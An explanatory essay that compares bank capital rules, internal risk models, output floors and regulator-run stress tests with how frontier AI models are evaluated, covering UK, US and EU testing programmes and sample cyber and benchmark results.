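# Bank stress tests, output floors and senior-manager rules as models for evaluating frontier AI

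## How banks came to measure their own risk, and what 2008 changed

A bank lends far more than its owners have put into it. Most of the money comes from depositors and other creditors, who expect all of it back, so governments make banks raise part of their funding as capital, which belongs to the owners and absorbs losses first. From the mid-1990s, regulators let large banks calculate much of the required amount with their own statistical models. The financial crisis of 2007–2009 showed how badly some of those models had measured risk, and regulators changed the rules. This history now interests people who work on AI policy, because the companies that train the most capable AI models also do much of the work of measuring the dangers those models pose. The legal scholar Kathryn Judge described the experience with bank stress tests for this audience in *Learning from other Domains to Advance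 AI Evaluation and Testing*.

### Capital, risk weights and the capital ratio

A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of assets: $20 billion of government bonds, $40 billion of mortgages and $40 billion of loans to companies. Depositors and other creditors supplied $94 billion of this, and the owners supplied $6 billion. If the bank loses $2 billion on its loans, the owners' stake shrinks to $4 billion and every depositor is still safe. A $7 billion loss would leave the bank owing $1 billion more than it has.

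The crudest rule would set a minimum leverage ratio, which is capital as a share of all assets and is 6% here. But under such a rule a bank needs as much capital for a government bond as for a loan of the same size to a struggling airline, and the airline pays more interest. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that banks would then have an incentive to hold the riskier assets. Regulators therefore multiply the value of each asset by a risk weight before adding them up. With weights of 0% for the bonds, 50% for the mortgages and 100% for the company loans, the invented bank has risk-weighted assets (RWA) of 0 + 20 + 40 = $60 billion. Its capital ratio is 6 divided by 60, or 10%.

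The first international agreement on capital, the Basel Accord of 1988 (Basel I), worked this way. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, set a few broad weights and a minimum ratio of 8%, which comes to $4.8 billion for the invented bank. Only part of that had to be owners' money. Subordinated debt and hybrids of debt and equity also counted as capital then, according to a 2009 House of Lords report, *Banking Supervision and Regulation*. Regulators narrowed the definition after the crisis, and the strictest measure today is common equity tier 1 (CET1).

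### Why regulators let the models in

Under Basel I's simple rules, every loan to a company carried the same weight, however risky the company. According to the Lords report, this weakened banks' incentive to lend safely and encouraged them to look for ways round the rule. One way was to securitise loans, bundling them and selling them to investors, which took the loans off banks' balance sheets and reduced their capital requirement. Lord Burns told the inquiry that Abbey, a British mortgage lender, had designed its securitisation programmes partly with this in mind.

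In 1996 the Basel Committee began allowing banks to use their own risk models for the trading book, the assets a bank holds for early sale. Basel II, the revised accord of June 2004, extended the idea to ordinary lending. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes how a bank, with its supervisor's approval, estimated the probability that each borrower would default. Under the advanced version, the bank also estimated how much of the loan it would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe by then. The Committee wrote formulas, common to all banks, that turned these estimates into a risk weight. The weight depended heavily on the bank's own estimates, and halving the estimated loss on default also halved the weight.

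There were decent reasons for doing this. A risk weight based on the actual borrower removes the reward for picking the riskiest loan in a broad category. Banks also know their own books best. Feldberg and Metrick (2021), in *Stress Tests and Policy*, concede that bankers still have that advantage, even though US supervisors now collect far more detailed data than before. The economist Charles Goodhart went further and told the Lords inquiry that regulators cannot decide which risk model is better. The BIS announcement, *G10 central bank governors and heads of supervision endorse the publication of…* (2004), also described lower capital requirements as an explicit incentive for banks to adopt more accurate measures of risk. The Committee meant to keep total required capital roughly where it was.

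Suppose the invented bank gets approval to use an internal model whose estimates lower the risk weight on mortgages to 15% and on company loans to 60%.

| Asset | Amount ($bn) | Regulator's weight | RWA ($bn) | Weight from the bank's model | RWA ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 | 15% | 6 |
| Company loans | 40 | 100% | 40 | 60% | 24 |
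| Total | 100 | | 60 | | 30 |

The loans are the same, but the capital ratio has doubled to 20% and the minimum capital has halved to $2.4 billion. Instead of reducing its capital, the bank can keep all $6 billion and grow. At an 8% minimum, $6 billion supports $75 billion of RWA. That allows $125 billion of assets in the same mix under the regulator's weights, and $250 billion under the bank's own. In the larger bank, losses of 2.4% of assets would wipe out the owners. This is fine if the loans are as safe as the model implies, but the ratio looks just as healthy if they are not.

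### What went wrong by 2008

The dates don't fit well with the common claim that Basel II's credit models were to blame for the crash. EU countries brought in the most advanced versions only on 1 January 2008, and the Lords report gave January 2010 as the planned date for the United States. Many banks had adopted the techniques early, so the models had some relevance, but the clearest failure was in the models for trading books, which had been used to set legal requirements for a decade.

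Banks used models to estimate the value at risk in their trading books, which is roughly the most a bank should expect to lose in 99 fortnights out of 100. They derived the figure from how prices had moved over a recent period, often only the last year or two. *The Turner Review* (2009), a report on the crisis by the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, explains why this misleads. A calm year yields a low figure, which encourages more trading and makes the market seem safer still. A single year may contain no disaster, and the assumption that profits and losses follow a bell curve makes disasters look rarer than they are. Each bank's model also assumed that the bank's own trades did not move prices, but in a panic everybody sells at once. Boards and top managers found the mathematics hard to follow, and in the FSA's judgement it gave them "false assurance" that they could ignore plainer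 warnings such as very fast growth in lending.

The resulting capital requirements were tiny. At one of four banks for which the FSA published 2007 figures, trading assets made up 57% of all assets but accounted for only 4% of the capital requirement. A loss of 0.1% on those assets would have used up the capital required against them. Banks had meanwhile filled their trading books with securities made from bundled loans, which were seldom traded and often had to be valued with models because they had no market price. Haldane (2013), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, wrote in *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* that trading-book risk weights were wrong by a factor of up to 50 during the crisis.

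Haldane also charted the average risk weight at 17 large international banks. It fell from over 70% in 1993 to below 40% at the end of 2011, and in the boom years these banks' assets grew to record multiples of their capital. He does not believe that bank assets had become half as risky, or bankers twice as good at managing them, which leaves the explanation that banks were "marking their own exams" and understating their risk. The chart is persuasive, but it does not show that the models alone caused the fall. If the fall was at all steady, much of it came before credit models counted towards the legal requirement, so banks must have achieved part of it by the older method of moving into assets with low official weights, which Haldane also allows for.

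Self-interest was only part of the problem. Feldberg and Metrick attribute the largest banks' capital shortfall mostly to the banks' failure to understand the risks they had kept in highly rated securities. The official risk weights missed these risks too. The Congressional Research Service notes that banks held highly rated mortgage securities partly because they paid more than other assets with the same weight, and then lost heavily on them. Having regulators judge risk instead of banks does little good when both make the same mistake.

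The US investment bank Bear Stearns had an estimated Basel capital ratio of 13.5% at the end of February 2008, above the 10% that its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), expected. On 16 March it agreed to a sale to JP Morgan Chase. *Chairman Cox Letter to Basel Committee in Support of New Guidance* (Cox, 2008) blames a loss of confidence among the firm's lenders, and reports that its pool of cash and easily sold assets shrank from $18.1 billion on 10 March to $2 billion on 13 March. Cox chaired the SEC and was defending its supervision with figures that Bear Stearns had supplied, so the 13.5% is weak evidence that the firm was sound. But if Cox was right about the cause, even an accurate capital ratio would not have revealed the danger.

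By September, Cox's tone had changed. *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) called the SEC's supervision programme for investment banks fundamentally flawed because the banks could opt in or out at will.

### Three defects and the corrections to them

Much of the reform after 2008 raised the amount and quality of capital that banks must hold. Three other reforms addressed who measures banks' risk and who is accountable for the measurements.

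Before the 2008 crisis, a bank chose the model it used to measure its own risk and, within limits, the period of historical data on which to run it. To correct this, regulators now run stress tests themselves. The regulator writes a hypothetical severe recession or market shock, collects the bank's data, and uses its own models to estimate the bank's losses and remaining capital. US authorities first did this in early 2009.

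The bank's own estimate also lowered the capital it had to hold. The Lords report points out that a bank that discovers its model understates the risk of default has a reason not to fix it, since fixing it would raise the bank's capital requirement. This argument is about incentives. It does not prove what any particular bank did, and it does not require anyone to have set out to cheat. The output floor limits how much a bank can gain from its own model by requiring RWA from internal models to be at least 72.5% of RWA under the standardised approach, in which the regulator sets the same weights for every bank. If the regulator's weights in the table were those of the standardised approach, the invented bank would have to report at least $43.5 billion of RWA instead of $30 billion.

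Finally, individuals were rarely held responsible for failures. The FSA had relied on boards and senior managers to balance risk and return. When it vetted people for key posts, it looked for past misconduct and largely left firms to judge their technical competence. Senior-manager rules make a named person responsible for each area of a bank. Under Britain's duty of responsibility, regulators can sanction that person for a breach in the area if he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

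### The same arrangement in frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It runs evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities, its behavior, or how well its safeguards hold. One evaluation might measure how many of a series of computer systems the model can break into. Another might test whether the model can be prompted to give instructions for a weapon, which it should refuse to do. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each result requires, such as tighter security once a model can do serious damage by hacking. Evaluation results feed into decisions about safeguards much as a bank's risk estimates feed into its capital requirement.

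Frontier developers write these frameworks themselves, run most of their own evaluations and judge the results. A law can require this work and still leave it to the developers. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce the risks.

The case for leaving so much to AI developers resembles the case for Basel II, which combined banks' own methods with supervisory review. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but also that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They recommend that governments begin with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply,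 urgently build up regulators' expertise, and introduce more specific rules over time. This approach depends heavily on how closely developers are monitored and on whether regulators gain the expertise before they need it.

A developer that writes its own safety framework has more latitude than banks had, because it chooses the test, the threshold and the consequence of crossing it. Banks put their estimates into formulas written by the Basel Committee, and the result had to meet a minimum the Committee set. Bank risk is also easier to measure. Capital and losses are both measured in money, and supervisors can compare forecast defaults with the defaults that follow. There is no agreed unit for a model's capacity to help with a cyberattack, and no long record of disasters to check a forecast against.

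A correction from banking therefore carries over to frontier AI only if AI has the defect it corrects and somebody has the means to apply it. For a regulator-run test, the means include a public body with its own tasks and methods, enough access to the model, and the power to act on a bad result. For senior-manager rules, they include a named person with a defined area and an authority able to sanction that person. The output floor could meet the first condition but not the second. A developer that avoids expensive safeguards because of a low score on its own tests may fully share the banks' defect. But the banks' floor is 72.5% of a figure that regulators already knew how to calculate, and a floor for AI would need an equivalent public measure.

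## How a regulator-run bank stress test works

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, runs the US stress test and uses the result to set part of each large bank's capital requirement. Banks with at least $100 billion in assets take part, the biggest every year and the rest every other year, so the Fed tested 22 banks in 2025 and 32 in 2026.

### From an imaginary recession to a capital ratio

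In the 2026 scenario (Federal Reserve, 2026), unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10% and the economy shrinks by 4.6%. House prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. Banks with big trading businesses also face a shock to market prices and the default of a major trading partner.

The scenario is hypothetical rather than a forecast, and the Fed deliberately makes it harsher when the economy is strong. Unemployment in the scenario must peak at 10% or more, so it rises further when it starts lower. Barr (2025) explains in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that the Fed does this because borrowers look safer in a boom than they are, and a model can badly underestimate how many will default in a downturn. Barr, a Fed governor, worked at the Treasury during the first US test in 2009 and took charge of the Fed's bank supervision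 in 2022.

Banks report detailed data on their loans, securities and trading positions, and the Fed feeds this data and the scenario into its models. A bank still collects interest and fees in a recession, so the models project revenue as well as losses. In the 2026 test, the 32 banks are projected to earn a combined $719 billion after running costs over nine quarters. Bad loans, trading losses and other items use up all but $1.2 billion of that.

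The losses come sooner than the revenue, however. The banks' combined CET1 ratio starts at 12.8%, falls to 11.2% in the fourth quarter and recovers to 12.7% by the end. The drop of 1.6 percentage points is worth roughly $200 billion of capital. The Fed uses the lowest point because a bank that fails in the fourth quarter gets no benefit from a recovery in the ninth. The ratio is harder to inflate because the Fed calculates RWA with the standardised approach, so a bank's internal models cannot lower the figure, and assumes that the bank keeps roughly the same assets throughout rather than cutting its lending.

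Individual banks' results vary widely. The ratio at First Citizens, a regional bank, falls from 11.2% to 6.7%, while the ratio at Charles Schwab, mainly a stockbroker, never drops below its starting level. Every bank has to stay above the legal minimum of 4.5%. But a bank that stays well above it can still face a higher requirement afterwards, because the size of the fall in its ratio determines how much extra capital it must hold.

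### Tests that use the banks' own models

In the EU-wide test, the European Banking Authority sets a common scenario and a detailed method, but each bank produces the projections with its own models. Supervisors then challenge the projections and can make the bank revise them. The Bank of England has also started from banks' own projections. It compares these across banks and with the results of the Bank's own models before settling on a final figure.

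This approach makes use of what banks know. Feldberg and Metrick think examiners can analyse a uniform portfolio of mortgages or credit card debt fairly easily, but may struggle with securities and derivatives worth billions of dollars and spread over many trading desks and legal entities. The bank's own model may well be better for these, provided the bank wants an accurate answer. Supervisors are better placed to compare banks, because they see every bank's confidential data and can ask why one bank expects half the mortgage losses of its rivals. When supervisors use a single set of models for all banks, as in the US, differences in the results come from differences in the banks' business, not from one bank's more optimistic assumptions. But any mistake in the Fed's models affects every bank's results.

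European regulators have also varied their scenarios more than the Fed has. In *Stress Testing*, Feldberg (2024) told Congress that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) ran exploratory scenarios every other year, and that the ECB was examining a cyberattack in 2024. The core of the Fed's scenario had hardly changed in a decade, though in 2024 the Fed added exploratory scenarios that did not affect capital requirements.

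### The 2009 test

The first US test was closer to today's European practice than to the Fed's current method. By early 2009 the government had already put large sums into the banks, but this had brought only temporary stability, according to the OCC (2010), another federal bank regulator. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, Bernanke (2009), who then chaired the Fed, described two problems. Investors expected heavy losses at the banks, and they were unusually unsure how heavy those losses would be.

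In February 2009 the Treasury announced the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), a test of the 19 largest US bank holding companies, which together held two-thirds of the assets in the banking system. The supervisors wrote a baseline scenario, which followed the consensus of private forecasters, and a "more adverse" one, in which unemployment passed 10% and house prices fell by more than another quarter by the end of 2010.

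More than 150 examiners and analysts from three agencies then spent ten weeks examining the banks' books. Each bank first submitted its own estimates of losses and revenue. Supervisors had given it a range of loss rates for every type of loan, such as 18–20% over two years for credit cards in the adverse scenario, and it could depart from the range only with evidence. Examiners checked the submissions for missing information and over-optimistic assumptions, and made banks correct them. Supervisors adjusted the figures again using their own judgement and comparisons with other banks. Finally, they ran their own statistical models on data that all 19 banks had supplied in a standard format, and they published their own estimates rather than the banks'.

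Under the adverse scenario, projected losses were about $600 billion over two years. The loan loss rate was 9.1%, higher than in any two-year period since 1920, including the Great Depression. Each bank needed enough capital to absorb its share of the losses and still end 2010 with common equity of at least 4% of risk-weighted assets. It also needed at least 6% in Tier 1 capital, a broader category that includes some preferred shares.

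Supervisors normally keep examination findings secret. But on 7 May 2009 they published estimates for each of the 19 banks by name because they believed openness would do more to reduce uncertainty, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). Ten of the 19 did not have enough capital.

| Bank | Shortfall on end-2008 figures ($bn) | Still to raise in May 2009 ($bn) | Raised by 9 November 2009 ($bn) |
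|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 46.5 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
| Wells Fargo | 17.3 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| GMAC | 6.7 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| Citigroup | 92.6 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Six others | 22.0 | 10.0 | 16.8 |
| Total | 185.0 | 74.6 | 76.6 |

The shortfall shrank from $185 billion to about $75 billion mainly because banks had sold businesses or restructured their capital since the end of 2008. Better revenue in early 2009 also helped. Almost all of the shortfall was in common equity, and the banks had nearly enough Tier 1 capital overall. A bank could therefore close part of the gap by persuading preferred shareholders to swap their shares for common shares. This strengthens the layer of capital that absorbs losses first but brings in no cash.

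The ten banks had six months, until November, to meet their targets. The Federal Reserve (2009) then announced that nine had done so without new money from the Treasury. The banks had issued $39 billion of new shares and similar securities, converted $23 billion of preferred shares and gained $9 billion from selling businesses and assets. These increases can fairly be called privately funded, but the conversions brought in no new money. Citigroup, for one, met its remaining target entirely through conversion.

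GMAC, which financed car purchases, could not raise enough capital. Regulators reduced its target, and in December the Treasury gave it $3.8 billion from a bailout programme for the car industry. These details come from *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

### How a bailout fund made honesty affordable

Before the results came out, the Treasury promised to supply capital to any of the 19 banks that could not find it elsewhere. Many people who study the episode think the test would not have worked without this promise.

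Suppose a supervisor has no such fund and finds that a large bank is $30 billion short. If it publishes the figure and private investors refuse to help, the bank's depositors and lenders have good reason to pull their money out, and the supervisor has set off the collapse it was trying to prevent. Foreseeing this, the supervisor is tempted to choose a milder scenario or keep quiet about the result. Investors know about this temptation, so they won't put much trust in a passing result. If the fund exists, the worst outcome is that the government becomes a large shareholder. The supervisor can then risk publishing bad results for some banks, which makes its good results for the others believable.

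Barr, who was involved, says that the backstop "played a big role" in the test's success. He also mentions government guarantees of bank funding and the Fed's emergency support, which reduced the danger of a run during the examination. The GAO reported that some industry observers feared that publishing sensitive results without public capital in reserve could start runs on the weaker banks. Others said that openness would help the public understand banks' risks and put useful pressure on their managers.

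The Treasury closed the fund in November 2009 without having spent any of it. The fund may still have helped, because private investors may have been more willing to buy bank shares knowing that the Treasury would cover any remaining shortfall. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the information, since both arrived together in a single episode. Early European tests had no comparable common fund behind them and were much less convincing, though they also differed from the US test in other ways.

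But a fund can also encourage leniency, since a government that must pay for shortfalls has a reason to prefer small ones. Critics in 2009 complained that the adverse scenario was too mild. However, bank officials told the GAO that the loss rates were harsher than the scenario implied, and nearly all of them considered the loss rates the better guide to how tough the test was. The supervisors do not seem to have used their discretion to go easy on the banks, at least on loans.

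### From emergency measure to annual requirement

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform law after the crisis, required annual stress tests. In 2011 the Fed began combining them with an annual review of large banks' capital plans. Most of the loss estimates now came from the Fed's own models. Banks still ran the scenario through their own models, but mainly so that supervisors could judge how well each bank understood and managed its risks.

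The Fed could object to a bank's plan on quantitative or qualitative grounds and stop the bank from paying money out to shareholders. It objected on quantitative grounds if the bank's capital fell too low in the test, and on qualitative grounds if it did not trust the way the bank measured its risks or planned its capital. In 2014, the Fed rejected Citigroup's plan on qualitative grounds even though the bank had passed the numerical test.

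Banks called the qualitative judgement subjective. They also complained that the test was separate from their ordinary capital requirement and that its results were hard to predict, which led them to hold more capital than they otherwise would. In 2020 the Fed dropped the qualitative objection, moved the assessment of banks' planning into ordinary supervision, and turned the test result into a capital requirement by formula. The stress capital buffer is the larger of 2.5% and this sum:

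**(CET1 ratio at the start − lowest projected CET1 ratio) + one year's planned dividends as a percentage of RWA**

In an invented example, a bank's CET1 ratio falls from 12.0% to 8.6% in the test, and the bank plans to pay dividends worth 0.6% of its RWA. Its buffer is the 3.4-point fall plus the 0.6% for dividends, or 4.0%, which comes to $8 billion if its RWA is $200 billion. With the 4.5% minimum added, the bank needs a CET1 ratio of 8.5% in normal times, or more if it is one of the giant banks that carry a further surcharge. Its actual ratio of 12.0% is comfortably above that. If the ratio fell below 8.5%, the bank could stay open, but limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses would apply automatically.

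A second bank has the same dividend plans, but its capital ratio falls by only 1.2 points. The fall and the dividends add up to 1.8%, so its buffer is the minimum of 2.5%. A slightly better or worse result would not change that buffer. This is quite common. In 2026 the median fall among the 32 banks was 1.8 points, and a bank with that result would have to plan dividends of more than 0.7% of RWA before its buffer rose above the minimum.

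The buffer gives banks more freedom over their dividends from month to month and directly rewards them for reducing the losses that the Fed's models predict. In Barr's view, it also leaves supervisors less room to account for what is unusual about a particular bank, because the capital requirement now depends on a formula.

### What the tests have achieved

Markets improved after the 2009 results. US banks and savings institutions issued $63 billion of common shares in the second quarter of that year, compared with $0.2 billion in the first. The GAO also found that the average annual cost of insuring $10,000 of debt against default, using credit default swaps, fell at 12 of the tested banks from $421 at the start of May to $245 at the start of June. But it had been $614 at the start of March, so it had begun to fall well before the results came out. The government and the Fed were doing many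 other things that spring, and the GAO says only that the results may have helped.

Event studies test whether stress test results gave investors new information. Researchers compare the change in a bank's share price around an announcement with the change predicted from the wider market's movement, and treat the difference as the effect of the news. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that investors had largely worked out for themselves which banks would be short of capital in the 2009 test, but not by how much. Shares in banks with larger gaps than expected did worse. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2017) found that later results also moved share prices and increased trading, with larger effects at riskier and more indebted banks. Investors evidently learned something new from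 the Fed, but share price reactions cannot show whether the Fed's estimates were right or whether the banks became safer.

The GAO tried to check the estimates against actual results. It halved the two-year projections to get a figure for 2009 and found that actual loan losses at the 19 banks were $141 billion, 38% below the projected $229 billion. The banks made money on trading, where the supervisors had projected large losses. The recession was milder than the adverse scenario, so these results don't show that the models were too pessimistic. Unemployment followed the scenario closely, but house prices and output held up better. The errors for individual banks could also be large. In some categories, GMAC lost more in 2009 alone than the supervisors had projected for two years.

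Large US banks' ratios of common equity to RWA have since risen from roughly 5% to 12% or more, according to Barr, who credits the tests with contributing directly. They probably did, since the ratio at the 19 banks rose from 5.3% to 8.3% in 2009 alone, when no other new capital rule was yet in force. It is much harder to say how much of the increase over the longer period was due to the tests, because regulators around the world were raising capital requirements at the same time.

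The tests have also affected lending. Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018), in *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests*, compared corporate loans from tested banks with those from other lenders and found that the tested banks lent less, especially to riskier borrowers. Tested banks are larger and faced several other new rules, so the result may also reflect those differences. Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues (2020), in *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending*, compared banks by how strongly the tests affected them. The most affected banks moved small-business lending from riskier areas to safer ones and charged more for small loans. Total credit did not fall, apparently because smaller banks took over some of the lending.

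Whether this is a success depends on where the risk goes. A tested bank that stops making dangerous loans is safer, but Feldberg and Metrick warn that the risk may move to lenders that regulators watch less closely, then return to the banks through their links with those lenders. They also note that economists are far from a full account of costs and benefits. Academic estimates of the best level of bank capital range from 9% to 25%.

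### The 2026 results and the missing crisis

All 32 banks passed the June 2026 test, with projected losses of $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio was projected to fall by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 to 2.8 points in the six previous tests. Campbell (2026) noted in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that this was the smallest fall since the 2020 reform. Vigna (2026) wondered in *Stress testing the stress tests* whether the tests were severe enough.

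The breakdown gives some support to that suspicion. Compared with 2025, higher loan losses and smaller gains on securities each worsened the result by about 0.2 points, while higher interest income improved it by 0.5 points. Part of that improvement came from the scenario, in which interest rates fell by less than the year before. The rest came from the banks having earned more interest in 2025, because the Fed's models project higher income in a recession for banks that have done well recently. A good year therefore raises projected revenue, much as a calm year before 2008 made trading books look safer than they were. The Fed's scenario rules only partly counteract this.

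The comparison with 2025 is imperfect because ten more banks took part in the new test. In the new scenario, the economy shrank by 4.6% instead of 7.8%, but share and commercial property prices fell further, and the Federal Reserve (2026) called the two scenarios similar in severity. When every bank passes, the reason could be strong banks or a weak test.

This test did not affect capital requirements, because the Federal Reserve (2026) had voted in February to leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027 while it considers public comments on its models and a proposal to average results over two years. Shortly after the results, JPMorgan Chase announced a 10% increase in its dividend and plans to buy back another $50 billion of its shares (Sweet, 2026).

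No banking crisis on the scale of 2008 has hit the United States since the tests began, so nobody yet knows whether the buffers are big enough or whether the Fed's models would predict the losses roughly correctly. The pandemic recession of 2020 came closest. Unemployment briefly exceeded 14%, well above the 10% in that year's scenario, but extensive government support for households and firms kept loan losses low. The banks' survival is therefore weak evidence that the tests work.

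The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 exposed a different gap. The bank, which was not in the annual test, failed after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Fed's scenarios usually include falling interest rates, as the 2026 one does. Feldberg thinks a test with rising rates would have been a useful exercise for the bank but might not have forced it to hold more capital, because higher rates also increase the interest income that the models project.

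## Government testing of frontier AI compared with the bank stress test

Governments already test frontier AI models, and some of the tests are hard. But the British and American programmes depend on developers' consent, and neither has a published rule that turns test results into requirements. For banks, the stress capital buffer does this by using stress test results to set capital requirements.

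### The testing programmes in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of testing, which covered hacking, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and models' influence on people. Developers take part voluntarily. Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed AISI. About two weeks later, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that neither company would give AISI its new models. AISI has since published results for two recent OpenAI models, so OpenAI did not withhold its models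 permanently.

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The center's new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI.

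CAISI published detailed evaluations of individual models until the summer of 2026, then stopped. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Work on testing methods still appears. In October, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of the risks models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of Scale's collaboration with CAISSI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February on draft guidance about uplift, the amount a model adds to what people could do without it. Outsiders can still read about how to test models, but they no longer learn from CAISSI how the newest ones performed.

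The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a separate process, described in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. A limited release would follow, to "trusted partners" that the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

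A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors.

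The EU has stronger powers on paper. Its AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when it cannot tell from the developer's documents whether the model complies, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand technical access, including source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

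Developers can voluntarily use the EU's 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to test models with systemic risk themselves and also to bring in qualified independent evaluators. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. Because the developer appoints the evaluator, the evaluation is external but not run by the government.

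In September 2026 the leaders of several US companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that also relies on outsiders. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company would set up internal controls, work with an external auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the findings. An earlier case study, *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation*, compares AI auditors to the credit rating agencies that failed before the 2008 crisis. Issuers paid those agencies to rate their securities.

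### A British test and an American one

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network that a model can attack without touching a real one). AISI developed its recent ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security than AISI's earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states the aim as finding out whether a model can discover and exploit a route by itself in a company network whose design has passed a security review.

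AISI ran three OpenAI models without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, included for comparison, failed every time. These counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

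Thesis9 also points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. It is still strong evidence of a jump in ability, since the newer models succeeded in every completed run, while the comparison model never succeeded. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

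The American example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI ran it on servers it controlled and compared it with several American models. The table shows some of the scores, as percentages.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
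|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite software tools in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
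| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

CAISI ran these tests on versions of the American models without their usual external filters, but it left their trained tendency to refuse in place. It used Z.ai's recommended settings for GLM-5.2. On the software and hacking tasks, each model worked as an agent, taking many steps with tools. A model could send up to 300 messages on each ExploitBench task. On PortBench and the hacking puzzles, it had a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), with input tokens counting for less than output tokens.

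CAISI combined results from many tests into one scale, using a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θ, each task *j* has a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))**

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the scores, then sets the scale so that a model 400 points stronger than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it 91% of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2 scored about the same overall as GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier.

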